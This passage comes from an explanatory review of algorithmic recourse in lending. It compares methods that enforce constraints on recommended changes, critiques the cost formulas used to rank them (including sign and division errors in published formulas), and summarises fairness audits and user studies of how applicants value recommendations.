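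A score of 100% means only that PAR's recommendations satisfied the specified rules. For Give Me Some Credit, the only two rules were that the number of dependants cannot change and age cannot decrease, so a recommendation to pay a bill late would have counted as actionable.

PAR cannot prove that someone has no recourse, because the network may have learned a poor recommendation for that person. The network is also trained for a particular set of immutable features, so if an applicant cannot change a feature that the designers assumed everyone could, the lender has to train a new network.

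### Searching real records

An algorithm can search the data for an approved person and recommend that person's profile instead of constructing a new one. This automatically rules out some impossible values, such as 0.4 bank accounts, because they don't occur in real records. The version of ElliCE that searches real records returns the nearest permitted record that all the models in its set approve.

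The same process can miss possible actions. In the German Credit example, ten of the twenty features were fixed, including age, housing, job level, credit history and the purpose of the loan. The applicant was a 44-year-old single man who wanted a new car, and a usable record would have to match him on all ten. The dataset has only 1,000 people and may well contain no such record, although the gradient version found a profile for him. Each additional constraint leaves fewer usable records, even when it doesn't reduce the number of possible actions.

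FACE, which looks for an approved profile in regions where data are plentiful, can both recommend forbidden changes and miss permitted ones. On the Adult data, it changed everyone's prediction, but only 57% of its recommendations were permitted. On Give Me Some Credit, it succeeded for 8.9% of people, while DiCE found a permitted change for 91.7%, so FACE missed an available change for at least four in five people.

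### Generating candidates and filtering them

DiCE lets a user choose which features can vary and set a permitted range for each. A feature left off the list is immutable, and a range that starts at the applicant's current value prevents the feature from decreasing. Neither option can link features, so joint constraints need a filter that discards any candidate that breaks them. DiCE's very low compliance rates in the PAR comparison suggest that it searched without some of the rules the researchers then used to score it. The rates also vary between experiments. *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* reports a much lower rate for DiCE on Give Me Some Credit than the 91.7% here.

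Filtering works with any model that returns a prediction, and it can enforce any rule that a program can check. If the rules are correct and the filter checks all of them, it removes every loophole. But a filter cannot supply a good candidate when the generator has not produced one, so it tends to replace loopholes with blindspots.

A language model can also generate the candidates. In *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets*, Tabei (2026) asks a language model for five proposals at a time, each changing up to three features. A separate program guarantees that the constraints hold by rejecting proposals that break them, and sends the rest to the decision model. The search then builds further proposals on promising candidates, and the language model is given a record of which earlier attempts failed.

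Tabei compared this search with three other methods on 400 people from four datasets. The constraints fixed some features, set ranges for others and allowed at most five changes in total. These are the numbers of people for whom each method found at least one permitted change that worked:

| Method | Successes out of 400 |
|---|---|
| DiCE | 398 |
| Language-model search | 395 |
| Growing Spheres | 12 |
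| C-CHVAE | 4 |

DiCE's result depended heavily on how many times it was allowed to evaluate the decision model. It returned nothing with a limit of 150 or 1,000 evaluations, and reached 398 successes with a limit of 10,000. An auditor who stopped at 1,000 would have concluded that none of the 400 had recourse.

Growing Spheres samples points at increasing distances from the applicant, and C-CHVAE generates whole new profiles from a learned model of the data. Both tend to change many features at once, which probably explains why they did badly under a limit of five changes.

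The language-model search had blindspots too. On the HELOC data, it failed for 4 of 100 people when each proposal could change up to three features, but succeeded for all 100 when the limit was five. The language model seems to have followed the rules fairly well. On average, the decision model evaluated 126.6 of at most 150 proposals per person, and rule-breaking, unreadable and repeated proposals together account for the remaining 16%.

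The language model's main benefit was variety, with an average of 75 distinct options per person compared with 21 for DiCE. But it took 232 seconds per person, compared with about one for DiCE, and its suggestions changed about twice as many features. Tabei's results favour DiCE for an applicant who needs one workable action.

### Constraints as logical rules

Iakovets, Samarathunga and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, write the constraints in answer set programming, a language in which a user states facts and rules and a solver lists every combination consistent with them. Their rules for the Adult data hold age and sex fixed. Weekly hours can change by 5 or 10 in either direction, education can move to a neighbouring level, and occupation can change only between listed pairs, such as sales and technical support. The solver lists the permitted profiles with one change, then those with two,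 and so on, and a neural network classifies each profile.

Each person has only about 57 permitted profiles on average. If the program checks all of them and none changes the prediction, this proves that no permitted action works, whatever the kind of model. Listing every profile becomes impractical as the number of features and values grows. Ustun and colleagues' integer program can handle far more combinations, but only because it uses the model's linear form. The section on cases where no permitted change is enough returns to listing.

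On 1,000 people from the Adult data, Iakovets and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Changed the prediction | Kept the rules | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE | 24.0% | 100% | 24.0% |
| Simplified VCNet | 32.5% | 45.2% | 14.6% |
| Simplified C-CHVAE | 53.1% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| DiCE | 74.2% | 4.2% | 3.1% |
| Random search | 77.8% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Simplified Wachter method | 13.1% | 0.8% | 0.1% |

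The comparison is unfair because only PACE was given the rules. Iakovets and colleagues therefore ran a second test on 200 people. When random search drew only from permitted profiles, it succeeded for 29.5% of the people, the same rate as PACE. When it ignored the rules and a filter removed the proposals that broke them, only 10.8% of its proposals survived and its success rate fell to 22.0%. PACE's advantage in the first test came from having the rules rather than from its symbolic solver.

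Listing every profile begins to outperform random sampling when more profiles are permitted. Iakovets and colleagues loosened the rules step by step, for example by letting education move several levels. With about 700 permitted profiles per person, a complete search succeeded for 76.7% of people and a random sample of 80 profiles succeeded for 66.7%, so random sampling had a blindspot for one person in ten.

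The rules had a larger effect than the search method. As Iakovets and colleagues loosened them, the success rate of a complete search rose from 24.0% to 82.7%. For most people who seemed unable to change their prediction, the only obstacle was that the original rules allowed such small steps.

Some of those rules are hard to defend. A person with some college education must earn two kinds of associate degree before a bachelor's, and a person with a master's can reach a doctorate only through professional school. The rules also let people move down a level, from a master's to a bachelor's, so PACE can recommend losing a degree and still score 100%. The task also counted a change of prediction in either direction as a success, so some of the successes may be changes from a high predicted income to a low one. One strength of the symbolic approach is that a reader can see faulty rules in the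 list of facts. Deleting the downward moves would make the education rule a direction constraint.

### Changing the model instead

The methods above search a fixed model. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (*Counterfactual Training*, 2026) try to train a model that relies less on features people cannot change. During training, their procedure uses a gradient search with masks to generate changed profiles for people in the data, and pairs each profile with a real record from the desired class. It penalises the model for scoring the generated profile higher than the real one.

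In a linear model, the difference between these two scores is the sum, over all features, of

weight × (generated value − real value)

Before calculating the penalty, the procedure replaces the real record's value of an immutable feature with the generated one. The penalty term for that feature is then zero, so it does not push the model to put more weight on the feature. The procedure makes the same replacement for a feature with a direction constraint whenever moving towards the real value would break the constraint. Under restrictive assumptions about the data, Altmeyer and colleagues prove that a linear model trained this way depends less on the immutable feature relative to the others. The result requires at least one other feature to be both changeable and useful for prediction.

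They measured how far people had to move to change their prediction when some features, such as age, were off limits. Across nine datasets, this distance fell by 18.5% on average compared with ordinary training. It fell by 66.0% on the Give Me Some Credit dataset but rose by 18.2% on credit-card default data. The result for the Adult dataset was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

Their measurements of the model's sensitivity to age cast doubt on the explanation for these results. On Give Me Some Credit, where the distance fell most, sensitivity rose from 0.16 to 0.71. On the credit-card data, sensitivity fell from 0.20 to zero, yet the distance rose. In both cases, something other than reliance on age must have determined how far people had to move. Altmeyer and colleagues suggest that the pressure towards typical profiles increased the distance on the credit-card data.

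Counterfactual training does not enforce constraints on advice, so a lender that used it would still need one of the other methods to find a permitted action for each applicant. Like ElliCE, counterfactual training accepts only constraints on single features.

The table lists what each method guarantees if the analyst has written the constraints correctly.

| Method | Immutable features and direction constraints | Joint constraints | Models | Can it prove that no action exists? |
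|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer program | Guaranteed | Guaranteed if written as linear equations or inequalities | Linear | Yes, if the grid is fine enough for any joint constraints |
| Gradient search (ElliCE) | Guaranteed | One-hot categories only | Linear models and neural networks | No |
| Search over real records | Guaranteed if a filter removes forbidden records | Guaranteed if the filter checks them | Any, though ElliCE's version needs a linear model or neural network | No |
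| Blocked outputs (PAR) | Guaranteed, by interval | One-hot categories and "if one rises, the other must" | Models with a gradient | No |
| DiCE with its own options | Guaranteed | Only with an added filter | Any, in its random-search version | No |
| Language-model search | Guaranteed by the checking program | Guaranteed if the program checks them | Any | No |
| Logical rules (PACE) | Guaranteed | Guaranteed | Any | Yes, if it checks every permitted profile |
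| Counterfactual training | Not enforced | Not enforced | Neural networks and other models with a gradient, trained anew | No |

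## Formulas for the cost of a change

An applicant often has several permitted ways to gain approval, and the algorithm uses a cost function to choose which one to recommend. Auditors also compare these costs to check whether recourse is harder for some groups than others. The most common formulas calculate cost from the training data or the target population rather than from people's judgments of how hard a change would be.

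### What a cost function must do

Ustun and colleagues write their rule that a larger change never costs less as

cost(a; x) ≤ cost(a + ε1_j; x)

where ε1_j adds a small positive amount, ε, to the change in feature j. This works for increases but not for decreases. Adding $1,000 to a change of −$4,000 gives −$3,000, which is a smaller repayment, and the inequality says that it must cost at least as much. Taken literally, it would make every decrease free. The condition they intend is that cost never falls as a change moves further from zero in either direction.

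A cost function ranks the actions in the action set, but it cannot replace a constraint. Giving a forbidden change a very high cost can produce impossible advice, as the loan example showed, and it also distorts audits. Suppose that nine of ten refused applicants can gain approval at a cost of 3, while the tenth could do so only by losing a degree, which the analyst has assigned a cost of 109. Nine people have fairly easy recourse and one has none, but the average cost of 13.6 makes it look as if all ten have recourse that is rather hard. Ustun and colleagues avoid this by reporting the share of people with recourse separately from the costs. Saarland University's *Paper accepted at ACM FAccT Conferrence* (2026) describes research that makes a similar separation for individuals, with hard constraints for the features a person can act on and soft constraints for their preferences and costs.

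### Distances between profiles

The simplest formula counts the features that change. It favours advice with few changes but ignores their size, so repaying $4,000 and repaying $8,000 both count as 1.

Adding up the absolute changes takes size into account, but the result depends on the units. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each change by a measure of how much the feature varies in the data:

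distance = sum over features k of |x′_k − x_k| / MAD_k

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of people's distances from a feature's median. For five people with debts of $1,000, $4,000, $5,000, $7,000 and $30,000, the median is $5,000 and the distances are $4,000, $1,000, $0, $2,000 and $25,000, so the MAD is $2,000. The standard deviation is about $10,500, mostly because of the $30,000 debt. Wachter and colleagues prefer the MAD partly because extreme values affect it less.

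They also want explanations that change few features, because these are easier to understand, and absolute distance tends to produce them. Suppose an applicant needs two points and can get one point per unit from either of two features. Under absolute distance, changing one feature by 2 units costs 2, and so does changing both by 1. If one feature gave slightly more points per unit, the lowest-cost action would change that feature alone. Squared distance spreads the change over many features because it adds up the squares of the changes. Changing one feature by 2 then costs 4, while changing both by 1 costs only 2.

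The choice made a large difference to the law students in Wachter and colleagues' experiment. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an LSAT score of 18.3, and the search looked for the nearest profile with an average prediction. With race restricted to its two recorded values, the results were:

| Distance | Grade average | LSAT score |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared, divided by standard deviation | 2.9 | 34.1 |
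| Absolute, divided by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

American grade averages normally stop at about 4, so the first profile is impossible. The search returned it because grade averages span a much smaller numerical range than LSAT scores, so a change of several grade points counts as small.

Two of these formulas have faults as printed. The second formula divides the squared change by the standard deviation instead of the variance, so the result still depends on the units. The formula with the MAD fails for most yes-or-no features. If 60% of people have no savings account, the median is 0 and most people are at distance 0 from it, so the MAD is 0 and the formula divides by zero. The same would happen with race in the law-school data unless the two groups were equal in size. Since some of the recommended profiles did change race, the software must have used a value other than 0.

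Even where the formula works, it treats a feature as easy to change if it differs a lot between people. This includes age, which people can't change. Wachter and colleagues call the formula "a sensible first choice" that should be refined for the task, and they did not offer it as a measure of effort. One of their arguments for absolute distance is that it suits a search for mistakes in a person's data. Later researchers adopted the formula for advice, where the assumption about which features are easy to change matters much more.

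### Percentile shifts

Ustun and colleagues measure a change by how far it moves a person in the ranking of the target population. Let Q_j(v) be the share of people whose value of feature j is v or lower. For audits, they propose the maximum percentile shift:

cost = the largest value, over all features j, of |Q_j(x_j + a_j) − Q_j(x_j)|

If the lowest possible cost is 0.25, every action that works must move at least one feature by 25 percentiles or more. Changing a feature's units does not affect the cost.

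This formula lets an auditor test several limits with one audit. An action keeps every feature within 50 percentiles of its present value exactly when its maximum shift is 0.5 or less. The auditor can therefore run the audit with very loose limits and count the people whose lowest cost is above 0.5. These people would lose their recourse if nobody could move a feature by more than 50 percentiles. To test a limit of 90 percentiles, the auditor can count the people whose lowest cost is above 0.9.

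This measure is simple, but it counts only the largest shift, so moving five features by 35 percentiles each costs the same as moving one. *On Counterfactual Explanations under Predictive Multiplicity* (2020) therefore reports both the maximum and the total percentile shift, which is the sum of the shifts. The paper compares a method that looks for profiles in dense parts of the data with two others. The dense-region method's suggestions were more likely to hold under different models, but they tended to cost more by both measures on both datasets.

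Percentile costs can be counterintuitive for yes-or-no features. If 60% of people have no savings account, opening one moves a person from the 60th percentile to the 100th, at a cost of 0.40. If only 5% had no account, opening one would cost 0.95, even though something that nearly everyone has is presumably easy to get. This happens because Q counts people at or below a value. If it counted only people strictly below, the cost would be the share without an account, which is 0.60 in the first case and 0.05 in the second.

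### The logarithmic version

For flipsets, Ustun and colleagues want costs to rise near the top of the ranking, since moving from the 90th percentile of income to the 95th is harder than moving from the 50th to the 55th. They propose the total log-percentile shift:

cost = sum over features j of log[(1 − Q_j(x_j + a_j)) / (1 − Q_j(x_j))]

This formula has the wrong sign for increases. When a feature rises, fewer people remain above the new value, so the fraction is below 1 and its logarithm is negative. The formula assigns a cost of −0.11 to moving from the 50th percentile to the 55th, and −0.69 to moving from the 90th to the 95th. A solver that minimises this sum would therefore recommend the largest increases available. The formula also breaks the paper's own rule that costs cannot be negative.

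Taking the absolute value of each logarithm fixes the sign. The two income changes then cost 0.11 and 0.69, as intended, and each halving of the share of people with higher values costs the same. But the formula fails at a feature's highest value, where Q_j is 1. A change to that value has infinite cost because the formula takes the logarithm of zero, and a change from it requires dividing by zero. Every yes-or-no feature has this problem, because "yes" is its highest value. An analyst could cap Q_j just below 1, but the cost would then depend on the cap. Opening a savings account would cost 3.69 with a cap of 0.99 and 5.99 with a cap of 0.999.

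The published flipsets cannot come from the formula as printed. In a 2018 workshop version, Ustun and colleagues give the same formula and say they used it for the credit-card customer's flipset. The first item in that flipset is a payment of $790, but under the printed formula a larger payment would always cost less. Their German Credit flipsets also include getting a telephone, a change from no to yes. The software must have calculated something else, so anyone who implements the cost function from the paper alone will get different advice.

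The corrected formula also suits some features better than others. It assigns the highest costs to changes near the top of the ranking, which makes sense for income but less sense for debt. Moving from the 95th percentile of debt to the 90th costs 0.69, while moving from the 10th to the 5th costs only 0.05, which implies that the last steps out of debt take almost no effort.

All of these formulas assign the same cost to a change and its reverse. Moving from the 40th percentile of savings to the 60th, for example, costs as much as moving back. Karimi and colleagues raised this objection to treating cost as distance.

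### One applicant under eight formulas

The invented lender's applicant can gain approval by repaying $4,000, or by opening an account and repaying $2,000. Assume for now that the account needs no deposit. Suppose also that debts of $8,000, $6,000 and $4,000 are at the 70th, 55th and 35th percentiles, that 60% of people have no account, and that debt has a MAD of $3,000 and a standard deviation of $4,000. With debt in thousands of dollars, the costs are:

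| Formula | Open an account and repay $2,000 | Repay $4,000 | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute changes | 3 | 4 | Account and repayment |
| Squared distance | 5 | 16 | Account and repayment |
| Number of features changed | 2 | 1 | Repayment alone |
| Absolute changes divided by MAD | Undefined | 1.33 | Undefined |
| Squared changes divided by variance | 4.42 | 1 | Repayment alone |
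| Maximum percentile shift | 0.40 | 0.35 | Repayment alone |
| Total percentile shift | 0.55 | 0.35 | Repayment alone |
| Total log-percentile shift, sign corrected | Infinite | 0.77 | Repayment alone |

For the maximum percentile shift, the account moves the applicant by 40 percentiles and the $2,000 repayment moves them by 15, so the cost is the larger shift, 0.40. Repaying $4,000 moves them by 35 percentiles. The advice changes between rows even though the model, the action set and the applicant stay the same.

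The faults in the formulas also change the advice here. As printed, the total log-percentile shift would give opening an account a cost of minus infinity, so the advice would be to open one. Dividing the squared changes by the standard deviation instead of the variance would give 3.04 for the account and repayment together and 4 for the repayment alone, which also reverses the advice. If debt were measured in tens of thousands of dollars, the same formula would give 2.14 and 0.40, which would reverse the advice again.

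Most of the formulas that adjust for the data favour the larger repayment because they assign a high cost to opening the account. In practice, opening an account might take an hour, while saving another $2,000 could take months. The plain sum gives better advice here, but only because debt happens to be measured in thousands of dollars.

### When the order of changes matters

All these formulas give an action the same cost whatever order the person makes the changes in. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2021), in *Ordered Counterfactual Explanation by Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization*, add a term for the order:

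cost = distance cost + γ × ordering cost

The distance cost can be any of the usual sums. The number γ sets how much the ordering cost matters.

To calculate the ordering cost, they use a matrix M, whose entry M_ij gives the change in feature j that follows from raising feature i by one unit. At each step, the person has to supply only the part of the change that earlier steps have not already produced:

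effort at step k = planned change − sum over earlier steps l of (M_lk × effort at step l)

The ordering cost is the sum of the absolute efforts, after scaling for units.

In the paper's invented loan data, one more level of job skill raises income by 6 units. An applicant who needs 6 more units of income could raise it directly, with an effort of 6, or gain a skill level first, with an effort of 1 for the skill and 6 − 6 × 1 = 0 for the income. If the scaling factors and the distance cost of the skill are all 1, the method recommends the skill when γ is above 0.2. Below 0.2, it recommends raising income directly, because the distance cost still includes the income gained through the skill.

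Another of their examples is less convincing. An applicant needs to raise income by 4 units, daily work by 1 and health by 3. One more unit of work adds 4 to income but takes 0.5 from health. The two orders compare as follows:

| Order | Effort on work | Effort on income | Effort on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, income, health | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Health, work, income | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Kanamori and colleagues conclude that the applicant should improve their health first. This order has a lower cost because they assume that later steps do not affect features already changed. By their matrix, however, working more would still take 0.5 from the applicant's health, leaving a gain of 2.5 instead of 3, so an applicant who follows this order may fall short of approval. The assumption is reasonable if the person can hold a feature at its new value, as in a structural intervention, but few people can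 do this with their health.

Kanamori and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that first finds the action with the lowest distance cost and then chooses an order step by step. Their method had a lower average total cost in every combination of four datasets and three kinds of model. The difference was largest for a neural network on the HELOC data (1.57 against 3.35) and very small for logistic regression on German Credit (4.81 against 4.90). These averages use the cost that their method is designed to minimise, so they don't measure whether people would find the advice easier to follow. Their method was also slower, taking 183 seconds per person in the HELOC case against 12.6 for the simpler one.

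The order can also change which action is best. For one person in a diabetes dataset, the simpler method recommended lowering body mass index by 6.25, while the ordered method recommended lowering blood glucose first and then body mass index by 5.05. Kanamori and colleagues estimated the effects between features from the data and assumed they were linear, so the quality of this advice depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

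### Can data measure effort?

Barocas and colleagues object to all formulas that take their scale from the data. To compare a higher income with a longer time in a job, a formula must set an exchange rate between dollars and years. They imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of income equivalent to a year of work, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. Suppose an applicant could qualify with either lender by earning $8,000 more or by staying in their job another year. The first lender counts the raise as 1.6 years and recommends staying, while the second counts it as 0.8 years and recommends the raise, even though the applicant's circumstances are the same.

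They argue that the real cost of the change in money, effort or time would be a better standard. None of the formulas above includes time. In one of their examples, an applicant needs either a $5,000 raise or six more months in the job. If getting the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. But an applicant who needs the loan now and can move to a better-paid job at once would do better to aim for the higher income.

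Changes can also have benefits outside the loan application. Barocas and colleagues point out that a higher income improves a person's life in general, so an applicant may prefer to raise their income even if that takes more effort. If a cost function assigns zero to doing nothing and zero or more to every change, it cannot represent a change that the person would be glad to make anyway.

Ustun and colleagues accept part of this objection. Their percentile formulas assume by default that a shift of one percentile is equally hard for every feature, but they suggest that an expert could instead rate each feature against a baseline. In the loan example, if an expert judges a percentile of the account feature to be half as hard as a percentile of debt, the cost of opening the account falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Opening it and repaying $2,000 then has a maximum shift of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for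 repaying $4,000, so the advice changes from the larger repayment to the combination. Barocas and colleagues reply that costs differ from person to person and that applicants themselves may be unable to list everything that matters. The next section covers asking applicants for their own costs.

### Costs from comparisons

Experts may know which of two changes is easier without knowing by how much. *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) gives the example that opening a new credit card is easier than paying off existing debt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning comparisons into scores, can convert such judgements into numbers. In the version in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* (2024), each feature f has a score β_f for how easy it is to change, and the probability that a person rates f as easier than g is

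e^β_f / (e^β_f + e^β_g)

The cost of changing f is then −β_f.

For example, suppose three in four people say that opening a savings account is easier than reducing debt. The odds are 3 to 1, so the two scores must differ by log 3, about 1.10. Scores of 0.55 for the account and −0.55 for debt would fit, giving costs of −0.55 and 0.55.

The comparisons determine only the difference between the costs. Adding 1 to both gives 0.45 and 1.55, which fit the answers equally well. But the two pairs can lead to different advice if an analyst adds up the costs of the features in an action. With the original costs, changing both features costs 0 and changing debt alone costs 0.55. After adding 1, changing both costs 2 and changing debt alone costs 1.55. *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons* uses estimates that combine the answers with a prior, an assumption about which scores are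 likely. A prior can settle whether the advice favours changing one feature or two, but the result then depends on that assumption rather than on what people said.

The model also measures agreement rather than effort. Everyone would agree that repaying $1,000 is easier than repaying $1,010, so without a prior, the model's estimate of the difference in cost would be infinite, although the real difference is tiny. A score for a whole feature does not show how cost grows with the size of the change, so an analyst still needs another formula to calculate that.

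In *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse*, Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues (2026) say that nobody had seriously benchmarked the cost functions used in recourse, either computationally or with people. They propose four metrics to test whether popular cost functions meet the minimum requirements for a meaningful distance. They also extend existing methods by using language models in place of human labellers, with prompts that describe what a cost should reflect.

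Methods based on the Bradley–Terry model did best, but only with the extra labels from language models. One likely reason is that they need many comparisons. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and estimating a probability for each pair takes several answers, which cost much less to collect from a language model than from people. Kenny and colleagues recommend this combination for practical use.

Their result is good evidence that comparisons are a better starting point than the spread of the data. But a cost function could meet these minimum requirements and still be wrong about what is hard for a particular applicant. Without information about the applicant, a language model's output can at best reflect what people in general find difficult. That would be enough to correct the odd result that opening a savings account is rated harder than repaying thousands of dollars.

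### Audits by age and sex

Ustun and colleagues used the maximum percentile shift to test what happens when a lender's training data leave out young adults. Lenders have few records of how young adults repay. They compared their two Give Me Some Credit models, one trained on 112,500 people of all ages and the other on the 98,120 who were at least 35. They set each model's threshold to approve 10% of people and used the same action set and cost function for both.

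The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the model trained on all ages and 0.66 under the model trained without under-35s. With the second model, at least half of the young adults in the comparison would have had to move some feature by 66 percentiles or more. The gap between the models was smaller in other age groups. Both models used the same threshold, actions and cost formula, so Ustun and colleagues attribute the gap to the young people missing from the training data. For their 28-year-old example, the flipset had four items under the first model and one under the second.

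The size of the gap should be interpreted with some caution because the action set allowed people to pay more bills late. The 28-year-old's flipset under the model trained on all ages, for example, includes an extra payment that is 60 to 89 days late. A first such late payment can be a very small percentile shift. If 95% of borrowers had none and 3% had one, its cost would be only 0.03. Some of the easy recourse under the all-ages model may therefore have consisted of paying late. An audit that did not let late-payment counts rise would show how much of the gap remains.

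The other audit compared men and women in the German Credit data, using a model trained without gender. Among people with the same true outcome and similar predicted risk, the cost of recourse could still differ between the sexes.

This is possible because people with the same score can have different options. The invented lender's applicant has $8,000 of debt, no account and a first degree, and scores −2. Someone with $10,000 of debt, an account and a first degree also scores 3 − 5 + 1 − 1 = −2. By the plain sum of changes, the cost of approval is 3 for the first applicant. The second already has an account, so must repay $4,000, at a cost of 4. If more women than men were in the second position, the average cost of recourse would be higher for women, even though the model does not use sex.

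Whether such a gap exists can depend on the cost function. Ustun and colleagues give flipsets for a woman and a man with similar predicted risk. In the first item of each flipset, the woman's loan falls from $7,432 to $3,684 and the man's from $15,857 to $7,968. The man's reduction is more than twice as large in dollars, but each loan falls by about half. Both items also include other changes, so a fair comparison would require a cost for every feature.

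Equal costs would not guarantee equal treatment either. In *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2026) argue that equal cost is a limited standard and that fair recourse depends on fairness in the original decisions. If a lender refuses half of one group and a tenth of another, and recourse has a cost of 3 for every refused person, the burden averaged over everyone in each group is 1.5 in the first and 0.3 in the second. Their method aims to reduce the burden on the worst-off group, and in their experiments it lowered the burden on all groups without reducing the classifier's overall accuracy.

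## What changes cost particular people

Every formula in the previous section gives two people with the same features the same cost for the same change, even if one can borrow money from a relative and the other supports a sick parent. Methods that minimise these costs also assume people will want the recommendation with the smallest change. Until recently, few researchers had checked this with the people concerned.

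### Do people prefer the nearest alternative?

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, tested the assumption on 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in a car loan. Participants imagined borrowing a third of their annual income and filled in a profile of 16 items, such as education, job rank, working hours and English test score. Two weeks later, each received a refusal with five recommendations, which the researchers had built from other people's profiles. One recommendation changed as few features as possible, another had the smallest total change, and the other three were random. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether each recommendation was a reasonable explanation for the refusal and whether they would carry it out. The researchers dropped 72 ratings of recommendations that included changes the participant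 called impossible, which left 1,738.

Distance made no difference to whether people accepted the explanation. People were most willing to act on the smallest changes, and their willingness fell at first as the distance grew, then levelled off. One participant, whose plan was to telework for two to four hours a day instead of less than two, commented "Almost same" and gave the explanation the lowest rating. Another, whose plan had ten changes, including a promotion from ordinary employee to company president, gave their explanation the highest rating.

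The study's design probably explains part of the result on acceptance. Under a hidden rule, anyone who asked for more than a quarter of their income was refused, so low income was the real reason for every refusal. But the profile did not include income, and each recommendation listed other differences between the participant and someone who earned enough. Participants therefore had good reason to doubt that a change such as teleworking a little more would have got them a loan. The result on willingness to act is more useful. It supports minimising distance when a small change would be enough, but choosing the nearest option may have no benefit when every option requires a large change.

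Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, asked people to choose between recommendations instead of rating them. In a pilot study, 20 online workers saw 20 refused loan applications, each with two ways to gain approval. One had the lower unweighted distance, which is the sum of the changes after dividing each by the feature's range. The other had the lower weighted distance, with weights based on the researchers' view of how hard each feature is to change.

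The workers chose the option with the lower plain distance in 63.81% of cases. Choosing at random would have given 50%, so plain distance did better than the researchers' weights, although Choudhury and colleagues present the result as evidence against plain distance. The weights failed partly because the workers disagreed. One worker ranked the loan amount first of the five features and another ranked it last. Researchers similarly disagree about whether applicants can change the loan amount in German Credit.

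The main study therefore estimated separate weights for each person. In a first interview, participants made 25 choices between pairs of recommendations, and Choudhury and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers. In a second interview, participants chose between new pairs, each with one option that had the lower plain distance and another that had the lower distance under their personal weights. The 41 people who completed both interviews chose the personally weighted option 80.2% of the time on average, and 31 of them chose it at least 70% of the time.

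This is good evidence that costs differ between people and that a short interview can capture much of the difference. However, the participants judged imaginary applications with only five features. As with any Bradley–Terry costs, the answers determine only the differences between the weights. A feature that is easier to change than average can therefore get a negative weight, and a larger change in it would then lower the total cost.

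The second interview also looked for limits. Suppose a participant would rather raise their income from $5,000 to $5,500 than cut their loan request from $10,000 to $9,000. The interviewer would increase the income target in steps until the participant switched to the smaller loan or rejected both options. If they accepted $8,000 but rejected both options at $8,500, their income limit lies between the two. Switching to the smaller loan is weaker evidence of a limit, because the participant may only have come to prefer it to the raise, so the interviewers also asked for reasons. One participant ruled out any credit score above 780 because reaching it would take years of on-time payments, and another ruled out raises of more than 20%.

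Choudhury and colleagues combine the two findings in a model of how people choose. A person first discards any recommendation that exceeds one of their limits, then picks the one with the lowest personally weighted distance. The second step predicted 27 of the 32 choices in which both options were within the person's limits. The test is small and uses the same interviews that suggested the model.

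### A target or a list of reasons

Personal weights cannot cover everything that matters to someone. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested what happens when advice leaves out an important circumstance. Participants acted as career counsellors for fictional students whom an employer had rejected for an internship. Each student had zero to five stars in each of four skills, and a hidden linear model determined who was accepted. The counsellor could choose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a timetable covering three semesters. The student was struggling to pay rent, so the aim was to get them accepted as soon as possible. The model had no information about the timetable or the urgency.

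Counsellors saw either a counterfactual explanation, which gave skill levels that would have led to acceptance, or reason codes, which listed three skills in order of importance. In half of the tasks, a student could complete the courses in the counterfactual within two semesters. In the other half, those courses took three semesters, although a different successful combination took two. These are the results for 100 participants, with semesters counted only for successful applications:

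| | Counterfactual | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 78.5% | 77.2% |
| Average semesters when the timetable suited the advice | 2.00 | 2.08 |
| Average semesters when the timetable conflicted with it | 2.90 | 2.47 |

Most people followed the counterfactual closely, even when this delayed the student. With reason codes, they were more willing to skip an important skill if its courses came late and move to the next skill on the list. Yet 74% said they preferred the counterfactual, often because it was specific. So people's preference for a kind of advice is weak evidence that it helps them more. A bar chart showing how much each skill mattered was also more popular than reason codes but did not lead to better results.

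Upadhyay and colleagues then compared reason codes with a pair of counterfactuals. The pair led to acceptance in 88.1% of cases, against 72.3% for reason codes. When at least one of the two counterfactuals fitted into two semesters, the pair also took less time than reason codes, at 2.13 semesters against 2.34. When neither fitted, the pair took longer, at 2.95 semesters against 2.36. Offering alternatives therefore saves time only if one of them suits the person. However, reason codes left more than a quarter of the students without an internship, which may be worse than a delay.

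Reason codes resemble the principal reasons that American lenders must give after a refusal, so lenders' notices may help applicants more than research on recourse usually assumes. But the codes were easy to use in the experiment because an extra star always improved an application, so the counsellors knew which way to change each skill. A lender's notice can leave applicants to guess which way to change a feature.

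### Options for someone whose costs are unknown

A lender could choose a set of alternatives so that one of them is likely to suit the applicant. Yadav, Hase and Bansal (2021), in *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users with Uncertain Cost Functions*, do this by generating many cost functions that a person might plausibly have. They then look for the set of recommendations with the lowest expected minimum cost:

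expected minimum cost = average, over the generated cost functions, of the cost of the cheapest recommendation in the set

The formula counts only the cheapest recommendation because a person needs to follow only one.

Suppose the invented lender's applicant is equally likely to be one of two kinds of person. Both find each $1,000 of repayment costs 1. For one, opening a savings account also costs 1. For the other it costs 4, perhaps because banks have turned them away before. The options compare as follows:

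| Recommendations offered | Account costs 1 | Account costs 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open an account and repay $2,000 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Repay $4,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
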